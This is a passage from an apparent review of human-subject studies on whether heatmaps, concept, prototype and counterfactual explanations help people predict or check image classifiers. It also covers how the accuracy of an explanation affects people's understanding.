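| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf results support the 2016 study, this time with a proper comparison. The unrelated map didn't help, so the benefit must have come from what the heatmaps showed about the classifier.

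Heatmaps also helped with the leaves. People who studied with Saliency maps correctly predicted about 85 per cent of the classifier's labels, compared with 75 per cent for people without heatmaps. They had learned something about how the classifier sorts leaves, but the score measures only agreement with the classifier, so it doesn't show whether they also learned to identify the true plant families.

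With the foxes, no group shown heatmaps did better than the group without them, which got about 60 per cent right. The Grad-CAM group got about 54 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The differences weren't statistically significant, so they don't show that heatmaps did harm. Colin and colleagues describe this as a test of whether people can understand a model's failures. But participants predicted labels and never had to say which were wrong, so the test covers failures only in the sense that half of the labels were wrong.

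Colin and colleagues suggest that the methods ranked differently for wolves and leaves because of how they work, but they didn't test this hypothesis. Saliency scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would change the classifier's score for the label. The resulting map is often speckled, so a field of snow can appear as scattered dots that are hard to recognise as one thing. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid from inside the network to the size of the photo, which gives broad, smooth patches. Occlusion moves a square a tenth of the photo's width across the photo and records how the score changes at each position, so its maps are coarse too. Broad patches can show an area of snow but are too coarse to pick out a leaf vein. SmoothGrad averages Saliency-style maps over many slightly noisy copies of the photo, which removes much of the speckle. It was the only method that helped significantly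 with both wolves and leaves.

### Why the fox heatmaps didn't help

One possible reason is that the fox heatmaps were unfaithful. Colin and colleagues checked this with the deletion score, and the fox heatmaps did not stand out as less faithful than the rest. For wolves and leaves, the least useful methods scored among the most faithful. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better. However, deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels, so the weak relationship between faithfulness and usefulness may partly reflect a poor measure of faithfulness. Experiments that deliberately vary an explanation's accuracy are a better test.

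The fox heatmaps were not complex enough, compared with the others, for complexity to explain why they failed. The researchers estimated each heatmap's complexity from its size as a JPEG file, because simpler images compress to smaller files. The simplest heatmaps were clearly the most useful for wolves, but the pattern for leaves was unclear.

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that heatmaps help less when the patches they highlight look alike in both classes. For each method, they cut out the highest-scoring patches from photos of both classes and measured how alike the patches looked, using a formula that approximates people's judgements of similarity. The scores ran from 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and huskies, from 0.28 to 0.44 for the two plant families, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across the 18 combinations of method and classifier, the published figures give a correlation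 of about −0.75 between how alike the patches were and how much the heatmaps helped.

They conclude that a heatmap shows where in a photo the evidence for a label lies, but not what about that place matters. A viewer who knows where to look can easily see the difference between snow and grass, but the ears of two fox species look much the same. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both, the viewer learns that ears matter, but not whether the classifier responds to how pointed they are or how broad they are at the base.

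Here the explanation doesn't match the question. A fox heatmap can correctly show which part of a photo influenced the label, but the participants had to predict new labels, so they needed to know what leads the network to choose "red fox" rather than "kit fox". Knowing that the ears mattered answers van Fraassen's contrastive question only if the two species' ears visibly differ. The wolf heatmaps left out the same kind of information, but this did no harm because everyone could see that the highlighted area was snow.

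The evidence for this account is only correlational. Nobody varied the similarity of the patches while holding everything else constant, and the 18 data points come from three classifiers that differ in other ways too. For example, one sentence about snow is enough to predict the wolf classifier's answers, but a network that keeps confusing two kinds of fox may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 photos, whatever explanation came with them. The published figures also include an exception. The patches that Integrated Gradients highlighted on the leaves scored 0.411 for similarity, at least as high as any score for the foxes, yet people who saw those heatmaps did significantly better than people who saw none. So there can't be a strict threshold of similarity above which heatmaps stop working, as Colin and colleagues suggest there might be.

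### Mistakes and unsuspected cues

An earlier experiment found that heatmaps help only a little with a general-purpose network. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photos. For each photo, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's answers. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples, but not of the photo they were asked about.

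People with heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photos. Showing people the network's numerical scores made no significant difference.

Participants found the network's mistakes especially hard to predict. Across all groups, their predictions were right 79.4 per cent of the time when the network had found the animal, 46.9 per cent when it reported one that wasn't there and 36.7 per cent when it missed one. They expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photos. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these cases.

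They suggest one reason heatmaps would be poor at explaining a miss. When a network fails to recognise a horse, there is very little evidence for "horse" in the photo to highlight, so the heatmap is nearly blank. It can't show what was missing, which is what the person wants to know.

Heatmaps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants listed the features they thought affected the network, 84 per cent of those listed by people with heatmaps were ones a heatmap could highlight, such as ears and legs. The figure was 55 per cent for people without heatmaps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. This change may have drawbacks as well as benefits. The brightness or contrast of a whole photo can affect a network's answer but isn't located in particular pixels, and a viewer who studies highlighted ears may stop considering brightness or contrast.

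In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a cue that a classifier relies on but nobody suspects. They trained classifiers to depend on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm the dependence, they added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the classifier switched to the label that went with the cue. They used a classifier as an example of a faulty one only if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time.

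They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. One of two groups was warned which false cues to look for. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the problem. SmoothGrad heatmaps didn't help even with the warning.

The students in the 2016 study had seen a husky in snow labeled "wolf", and 12 of the 27 had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, so for many of them the heatmap confirmed a suspicion. An engineer whose test images all lack the false cue doesn't get that hint. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from faulty and sound classifiers on images without the cue, and the differences did not reliably reveal the fault. They also found that heatmaps sometimes made a classifier appear to rely on a cue when it did not. To test a suspicion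 with heatmaps, they advise using images that contain the suspected cue and computing the heatmap for the label that the cue is thought to produce.

### Is the label right?

Other experiments addressed the shepherd's question of whether a particular label is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public photos with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that gives the label the highest confidence. Another group saw a map marking the most prominent object in the photo, made by a program that had no access to the network's answer.

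The photos came from either all of ImageNet, which includes many everyday objects, or a collection of 120 dog breeds. A third of them were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| What people saw besides the photo and label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
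| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |

On ImageNet, people did about equally well with all three kinds of map. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on an ordinary mix of unaltered photos, where few labels are wrong. For ImageNet, automatically accepting every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people who also saw a map were right up to 88.8 per cent of the time.

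So heatmaps can help people judge labels for familiar objects. But the map of the most prominent object, which contains no information about why the network chose its label, beat the automatic rule by about as much as the real heatmaps did. Perhaps both kinds of map just direct people's eyes to the right object. In the wolf experiment, a map unrelated to the classifier was useless because people had to predict what the classifier would do.

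On unaltered photos of dogs, people who saw the classifier's confidence did worse than the automatic rule, whether or not they also saw a heatmap. Most people can recognise a kettle but not an obscure breed of dog, so participants lacked the knowledge to check the classifier's label.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) came close to testing people with no task knowledge. They used photos of 200 bird species and hid the species names, so participants had little besides the explanations to judge by. Fifty people took part in each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its heatmap and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In another, they saw four heatmaps of the same photo, one for each of four possible species. They picked the heatmap they thought was for the correct species and the one they thought was for the species the model had predicted.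 The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

| Task | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the model's prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Picked the correct species out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the model's choice out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time in the last two rows. When the model was wrong, people could often tell which species it had chosen, but they were no better than chance at identifying the correct species. This is roughly what Chen and colleagues' theorem predicts for people without task knowledge. Results with ImageNet photos were similar, but people were worse at identifying the model's choice.

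Kim and colleagues interpret the first row as confirmation bias, because people believed two-thirds of the wrong predictions when they saw a heatmap. But no group judged the predictions without a heatmap, so the heatmaps may not be the reason people believed them. The study does show that the heatmaps did little to warn people that a prediction was wrong.

The experiments included BagNet, a model that scores small patches of a photo for each label, adds up the scores and chooses the label with the highest total. Its heatmaps show those scores, so they are about as faithful as a heatmap can be, and the reddest of the four heatmaps is always the one for the label the model chose. But people identified BagNet's choice of bird only 50.4 per cent of the time when BagNet was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked too similar.

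Neither study found an automatic score that could replace these tests. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the match between a heatmap and a hand-drawn box around the object correlated only weakly (at most 0.22) with the accuracy of people's judgements. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a wider review, also found that the task matters. It compared 68 studies of heatmaps for images. The heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but null results and even harm were quite common. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI system, such as predicting its answer, than when it was about the image. In tasks about the system, heatmaps usually helped only when its answer was wrong, since a person who recognises the object can predict a correct answer without help. In tasks about the image, they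 usually helped only when the system was right. Although the choice of heatmap method mattered a great deal for the wolves, it made little difference overall.

### Newer vision models

These experiments used older networks, such as VGG16, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Many current systems use vision transformers, which divide a photo into patches and process them together. Developers often train these models on huge collections of images before adapting them to a particular task. The experiments don't show how well people would predict the outputs of these newer models.

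Several recent papers that propose new methods include studies with people, but the tasks differ. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from two networks and preferred those from the new one. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted it. In Hase and Bansal's experiments, such ratings did not predict how much explanations helped people.

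In two other studies, the questions had right answers. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people saw photos containing at least two objects and had to work out which object a heatmap was for. This tests whether a heatmap points clearly to one object, but not whether people can predict what the model will do with another photo. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap and a photo with parts hidden, and answered "What is this object?" A faithful heatmap of the snow classifier would do badly on this test, because nobody who sees only snow would answer "a wolf".

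In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested "where" and "what" separately on six vision transformers. They explained internal features of the models rather than single predictions, and found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of simpler components. Participants learned about a feature from an artificial image and nine photos that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps showing where in each photo it is active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photo or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

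A click on a spot with average activity scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. The typical score was 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled photos. For four similarly sized models with broader training (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP), typical scores ranged from 71 to 80. People's descriptions of these four models' features also matched the photos less well. Models that were better at classifying images or outlining objects were not significantly easier or harder to understand, but a comparison of only six models could miss a weak or moderate relationship.

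The study doesn't show what the heatmaps contributed, because everyone saw them together with the other images, but it bears on an alternative explanation of the fox result. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2025), one of the researchers behind the fox experiment, considers two reasons why heatmaps help so little in complex cases. Heatmaps may leave out what the model detects, or the model may work too differently from human reasoning for people to follow it.

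The results for the six transformers suggest that both reasons may play a part. Models that grouped things into broad categories much as people do were easier to understand (a correlation of 0.84 with the click scores), but relying on the same areas of a photo as people do was only weakly related to how easy a model was to understand (0.14). So even when a heatmap highlights the place where a person would have looked, the person may not understand what the model detects there. But the tests of "where" and "what" ranked the six models in much the same way, so the two kinds of understanding may be less separate than the fox experiment suggested.

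People were poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features but worst at locating that model's features in new photos.

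## Do concepts, examples and counterfactuals add what heatmaps leave out?

A heatmap can show that a network relied on a fox's ears but not what it detected there. Three other kinds of explanation are meant to supply that information. For the husky in the snow, a concept-based explanation would list the features that counted towards the label, with "snow" at the top. An example-based explanation would show similar training photos, probably of wolves in snow. A counterfactual image would show the photo with a change that alters the label, such as grass in place of the snow.

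Experiments with people suggest that these explanations add some of what heatmaps leave out, but not all of it. Counterfactual images helped people notice that a classifier relied on colour, which a heatmap can't separate from shape when both belong to the same object. But people did about as well overall with a page of images sorted by the classifier's output. In the same experiment, people given explanations made of discovered concepts did worse than guessing.

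### How the three kinds work

To explain a model with named concepts, researchers need a second collection of photos in which people have marked things such as "bed" or "sky". In the simplest method examined in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, researchers run the model on those photos and fit a weighted sum of the marked concepts to reproduce the model's labels as closely as possible. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation.

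Other methods discover concepts without marked photos. Fel's thesis presents one called CRAFT, which extracts recurring patterns from the network's activity and scores how much each one matters. Nobody has named these patterns, so the viewer has to work out what each one stands for. Fel also shows that such methods implicitly score concepts with the same techniques that heatmaps apply to pixels, so flaws in those techniques may carry over.

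Example-based methods search the training data for the cases the network treats as most similar to the one being explained. Prototype networks build this comparison into the model. ProtoPNet, for example, stores ten image patches for each of 200 bird species. It finds the region of a new photo that best matches each patch, multiplies each similarity score by a weight, and chooses the species with the highest total.

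Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe the most influential counterfactual method, Min-Edit, which starts from an image I and looks for the edited image I′ that minimises

(b(I′) − p)² + λ‖I − I′‖₁

Here b(I′) is the model's probability for the desired label, p is the target for that probability, and the last term is the sum of the changes to all the pixels, weighted by λ. Suppose two edits both bring "husky" up to the target. One replaces the snow with grass, changing brightness by a total of 4,000 units, and the other adjusts scattered pixels by a total of 5. The second edit scores better under the formula, although nobody could see the difference it makes to the image. Several later methods therefore add a model of what realistic images look like.

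### A test with invented animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared concepts and counterfactuals with a much simpler method. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody would have prior knowledge of the task. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Clear-cut Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that their classifier used leg position, colour and block shape, while background and posture had no consistent effect.

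One group of participants saw 50 images sorted into five columns, from those the classifier confidently labelled Peeky to those it confidently labelled Stretchy. A second group saw rows of counterfactuals, in which one animal gradually changed into the other. A third saw discovered concepts, each with five images and highlighted regions. Everyone then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time. The analysis covers 192 of the 240 participants. The table gives the share of correct answers.

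| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images wasn't significant. Counterfactuals did help significantly with leg position and colour, but those comparisons were unplanned. The relevance of colour was hard to spot in the sorted images because both animals came in both colours. Many people expected a relevant colour to separate the animals perfectly, so they ruled colour out when it didn't. A counterfactual row makes the connection easier to see, because a single animal turns redder as its legs move outwards.

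The same rows misled some people about the background, which also changed very slightly from one image to the next. Twenty-one people wrote that they noticed this, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. A counterfactual method therefore has to keep irrelevant features unchanged, since viewers may take any visible change as evidence of what matters.

With concepts, fewer than half of the answers were right for every attribute, and about four in five people wrongly thought the background mattered. One participant complained that every image had at least "the entire animal highlighted", which covers its legs, colour and shape. The concepts were supposed to show what the classifier detected, but people had to infer this from highlighted regions, as they do with heatmaps. Sixt and colleagues designed the images to be hard for heatmaps and didn't include a heatmap group, so we can't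 tell from the study how much better counterfactuals would have done than heatmaps.

### Concepts depend on who named them

A named concept means the viewer doesn't have to interpret a highlighted region, but the name may reflect the photo collection as much as the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with labels from two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts behind the label "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also used both collections to name 123 units inside the network, and 60 received very different names. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

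The wolf classifier could have the same problem. If snow were not labeled in the collection, the explanation would have to use something that often appears with snow, such as "mountain", and the engineer would get a clear but misleading answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a collection similar to the model's training data, but few collections have concept labels.

Even with a suitable collection, concepts that tend to occur together are hard to separate. Some methods represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) used artificial images to show that the directions for "red" and "triangle" can become entangled when red objects are often triangles. Likewise, an explanation that attributes a prediction to "snow" might partly reflect the pale light that comes with it.

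Ramaswamy and colleagues also doubt that classifiers build their labels out of the concepts in these explanations. One method explained the label "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. The researchers trained simple models to recognise each concept, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it unlikely that the classifier first recognises a bathtub and then infers a bathroom, though it might still respond to some rough cue that bathtubs share.

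People also struggled to recognise the concepts. In an experiment with 125 participants, some ticked the concepts they could see in a photo, and the explanation turned their ticks into a score for each of four scenes. They found 71.7 per cent of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, but only 56.8 per cent when it had 32. The highest-scoring scene matched the model's label 64.8 per cent of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6 per cent with 32. The experiment used only photos for which perfect ticking would give the model's label, so the mismatches came from errors in reading the photo.

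Another group saw ten example photos for each scene instead of concepts, and correctly predicted 60 per cent of the labels. They typically spent 11.6 seconds on each photo, while people with 8 concepts spent 17.4 seconds and people with 32 spent 46.2. Naming the features therefore helped people predict this model only slightly more than showing examples did.

### Seeing the resemblance

Examples and prototypes are useful only if people can see why the model treats two images as similar. Kim and colleagues tested prototype networks on the same bird photos they had used for heatmaps. When the model was right, people choosing among four species picked the correct one 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet's matching patches and 71.2 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps. With ProtoTree, which arranges the patches in a decision tree, they were correct 33.8 per cent of the time, compared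 with 25 per cent for guessing. People believed 53.6 per cent of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, fewer than with Grad-CAM, but the heatmaps came from a different bird classifier.

The participants seemed to understand decision trees, since they correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple one. But their ratings of how similar two patches were differed from the models' scores, and had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's (0.06).

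Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that this test hid the models' similarity scores and marked the matching regions with rectangles, which can cover more than the model uses. They traced the regions more precisely and tested six prototype methods on images of birds, cars, cats and dogs. Depending on the method, people judged that 52 to 95 per cent of the prototypes showed an identifying part of the subject. But they judged a prototype and its matching region to be similar only 32 to 43 per cent of the time, so the rectangles alone didn't cause the disagreement about resemblance.

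The participants could still predict the models' choices, with 85 to 96 per cent accuracy for four of the methods and 49 per cent for a fifth method. But each prototype came with a confidence score and the number of the class it stood for, so a person could often find the answer by comparing the numbers, without looking at the photos. The high accuracy shows that people can follow the final step of the calculation, but not that they know what the model detects in a bird.

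People also need to know how much the members of a category can vary. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers a network's labels for handwritten digits, each with three similar digits from the training data. Half the digits were familiar Arabic numerals and half were from Kannada, a language of southern India. When neutral ratings are left out, people recognised 77 per cent of the network's errors on the familiar digits but only 43 per cent on the Kannada ones. They had seen a standard version of each Kannada digit beforehand, but they didn't know how much a handwritten one could differ from it and still be the same digit.

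Everyone in this study saw examples, so it doesn't measure whether the examples helped. Ford and Keane describe earlier experiments with familiar digits in which some people saw examples and others didn't. Those who saw them rated the network's errors as less wrong, though they still recognised them as errors. A 5 that the network reads as a 3 may well look like some of the 3s it was trained on, so examples that help explain the mistake can also make it look reasonable.

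### What people change in a misread digit

Delaney and colleagues compared machine-made counterfactuals with ones that people drew. They gave 42 computer science students 50 digits that a network had mislabelled, such as a 5 labelled "3", and asked them to edit each image to help the network label it correctly. The researchers then used four counterfactual methods to correct the same digits.

The students made larger changes than Min-Edit and two of the other methods, even when asked to make the smallest change possible. The fourth method, Revise, makes its changes through a generative model, and its edits were at least as large as the students'. But by the researchers' measure, the students' digits were closer to typical examples of the correct digit than any method's were. In a small pilot, five people edited simple drawings in the same way. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom,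 they added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms changed pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and Revise produced nothing.

From this, Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical examples. But the students were repairing images, not choosing between explanations, and nobody tested whether their edits would help another person understand the network. The two kinds of edit also explain different things. Adding rotor blades shows what the drawing needed to look like a helicopter, which is useful to the person who drew it. The tiny pixel changes show what this network is sensitive to, which an engineer might want to know if someone made the changes visible.

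The earlier experiments that Delaney and colleagues review don't settle which kind of image helps. In the largest, 1,150 people made quick sketches for a classifier to recognise. When it failed, people's ratings of how well they understood the system improved if they saw other drawings of the same object, but not if they saw similar drawings of different objects, a simple form of counterfactual.

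### Choosing examples for a particular person

Because people know different things, *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm that chooses examples to suit each person. It uses a person's labels for some images to estimate how much they rely on each of several discovered concepts. It then picks training images where it predicts the person will have little confidence in the model's label, because research on learning suggests that people learn most from mistakes they were sure about.

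In the experiment, 100 people studied 20 images with heatmaps and the model's labels, then predicted its labels for 15 new images. They did this for four similar kinds of bird and four kinds of road sign. I-CEE chose the study images for half of the participants, and Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that treats all users alike, chose them for the rest. I-CEE improved accuracy by 11.5 per cent on road signs but made no significant difference on birds. On the six bird test photos that the model had mislabelled, people scored 46.3 per cent with I-CEE and 40.3 per cent with Bayesian Teaching.

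The road sign result is weak evidence for personal tailoring because the researchers didn't fit the examples to each participant. Every participant first studied two groups of images that together contained all four classes, and the researchers chose the examples for a simulated user who could tell only those two groups apart. Rong and colleagues suggest that Bayesian Teaching did worse on road signs because its examples showed the important features of only two classes. If so, some of the gain may have come from covering all four classes, which would help any learner.

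### Prototypes in the clinic

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested prototype-based explanations with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. These explanations matched regions of an ultrasound image to regions of training images from fetuses of known age. The clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart.

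The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations. The second improvement wasn't significant, and because everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice could explain it. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by adopting its estimates.

The average change was small, but clinicians differed widely. With explanations, six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who had improved, but with only ten people, that pattern could easily change in a larger study.

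The clinicians' comments suggest how an explanation can do harm. One clinician, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and stopped looking at its estimates, which were usually better than the clinicians' own. Another found that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the image. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations didn't fit the way the clinicians reason. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age from measurements such as head circumference and aren't trained to judge it by eye. The prototypes showed them what the model had matched, but they had little basis for judging whether the match was a good sign of age.

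## Does a more accurate explanation help people more?

The prototypes in the ultrasound study came from the model's own calculation, yet four of the ten clinicians became less accurate when shown them. Developers of explanation methods mostly assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better. They design new methods to score well on faithfulness and rank existing ones by it, usually without testing them on people.

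Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, give several reasons to doubt that a more accurate explanation helps people more. People may not notice a small difference in faithfulness, or the difference may lie in a part of the explanation they ignore. They may also learn well enough from an explanation that is only roughly right. Earlier studies couldn't settle the question. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful heatmaps were and how much they helped, but the methods they compared also produced maps that looked very different. Baer and colleagues instead varied an explanation's accuracy while keeping its appearance the same.

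### Highlights that miss the mark

Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI system would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers made each curve from 200 points of random ups and downs, then added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random position. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could hardly pick out the added one by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked where it was. Participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject, as people can with wolves and snow.

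The researchers didn't use a real AI system. They used the class of the added shape as the system's label, so they knew exactly which region a correct heatmap should highlight. Nobody knows this for certain with a trained network. One group saw highlights that lined up with the added shape. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlights left or right so that they overlapped the true region by only 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

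Participants practised by predicting the system's labels for 20 curves, seeing the correct label after each prediction. They then predicted the labels of 20 more curves without feedback. They saw highlights throughout, but a highlight's position was unrelated to the class, so they still had to look at the curve under it and know what to look for. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Overlap with the true region | Average correct predictions | Standard deviation (points) | Named the rule |
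|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy clearly mattered, since people with 70 or 55 per cent overlap did significantly worse than people with perfect highlights. The result for 85 per cent overlap is inconclusive. The average score was 6.6 percentage points lower than with perfect highlights, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. That range includes both no fall and a fall of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, which Baer and colleagues had chosen as the smallest fall they wanted to be able to rule out. The uncertainty is unfortunate for developers, because competing explanation methods could plausibly differ by about as much as these two groups of highlights did.

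The average hardly changed between 70 and 55 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points. They interpret this as a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, below which more errors in the explanation make no difference. But the group at 70 per cent was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had almost no room to get worse. A steady decline that stopped once everyone was guessing would produce the same flat stretch.

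With perfect highlights, individual scores fell into two clusters, one high and one near 50 per cent. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Less accurate highlights therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the system at all, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. This may be because a shifted highlight covers only one side of a peak, which looks like a slope. The shifts went in both directions, so the same class could appear as a rise on one curve and a fall on the next.

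Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the labels. Baer and colleagues can't say why the others failed, but the highlights showed only where to look. People had to work out for themselves what mattered there, as with the ears of the two fox species. When the researchers asked what pattern the system used, six people in this group described only the highlighting, not the curve. They may not have understood what the colours were for. The study had no group without highlights, so it doesn't show whether a badly placed highlight is worse than none.

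### Predicting, explaining and feeling sure

Of the 23 people who were given perfect highlights and correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of the labels, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. In Speith and colleagues' terms, these 11 could predict the system but not explain it.

Some participants may have known more than they could put into words, since an unfamiliar curve is hard to describe. The coding was also sometimes generous, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as naming the rule. With perfect highlights, though, most people who named the rule could also use it, and 12 of the 14 predicted at least 80 per cent of the labels correctly. At 85 per cent overlap, only 8 of the 17 people who named the rule predicted that well.

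People's sense of their own understanding was a poor guide to either ability. With perfect highlights, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI system worked. Agreement was still 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent at 55 per cent overlap, even though the average person in these two groups barely did better than a coin flip.

People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were perfect (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. In the two least accurate groups, this was partly because people differed little in skill. If they had flipped a coin for each of the 20 curves, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figures were 13.1 and 12.5. Scores varied more at 85 per cent overlap, so this explains less of the weak correlations there.

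Among the people who saw perfect highlights, ratings correlated slightly with their accuracy for those who predicted well and not at all for the rest. A developer who relies on a satisfaction survey would therefore learn least about the users the explanation did not help.

### Reasons that are wrong about the task

Other researchers have given people explanations that are wrong in a different sense. They judged each explanation against the facts of the task or the AI system's answer, not against how the system worked. By that standard, "there is snow in the background" is a wrong explanation for the label "wolf", even though it accurately describes how the snow classifier works.

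Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The language model GPT-4o supplied advice that was always right, along with explanations in words, some of which were wrong. The wrong explanations pointed to features visible in the photo that belonged to a different style. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

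| Help during the task | Correct during the task | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

During the task, people did significantly worse with wrong explanations than with correct ones, but not significantly worse than with advice alone. Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task later, but their evidence for this is weak. The 9-point difference on the later test wasn't significant (p = 0.085), and people who had seen wrong explanations did nearly as well as those who had seen only advice. The better evidence of lasting harm comes from people's written descriptions of the three styles, on which those who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6 per cent on average,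 significantly less than the 62.4 per cent of those who had seen only advice.

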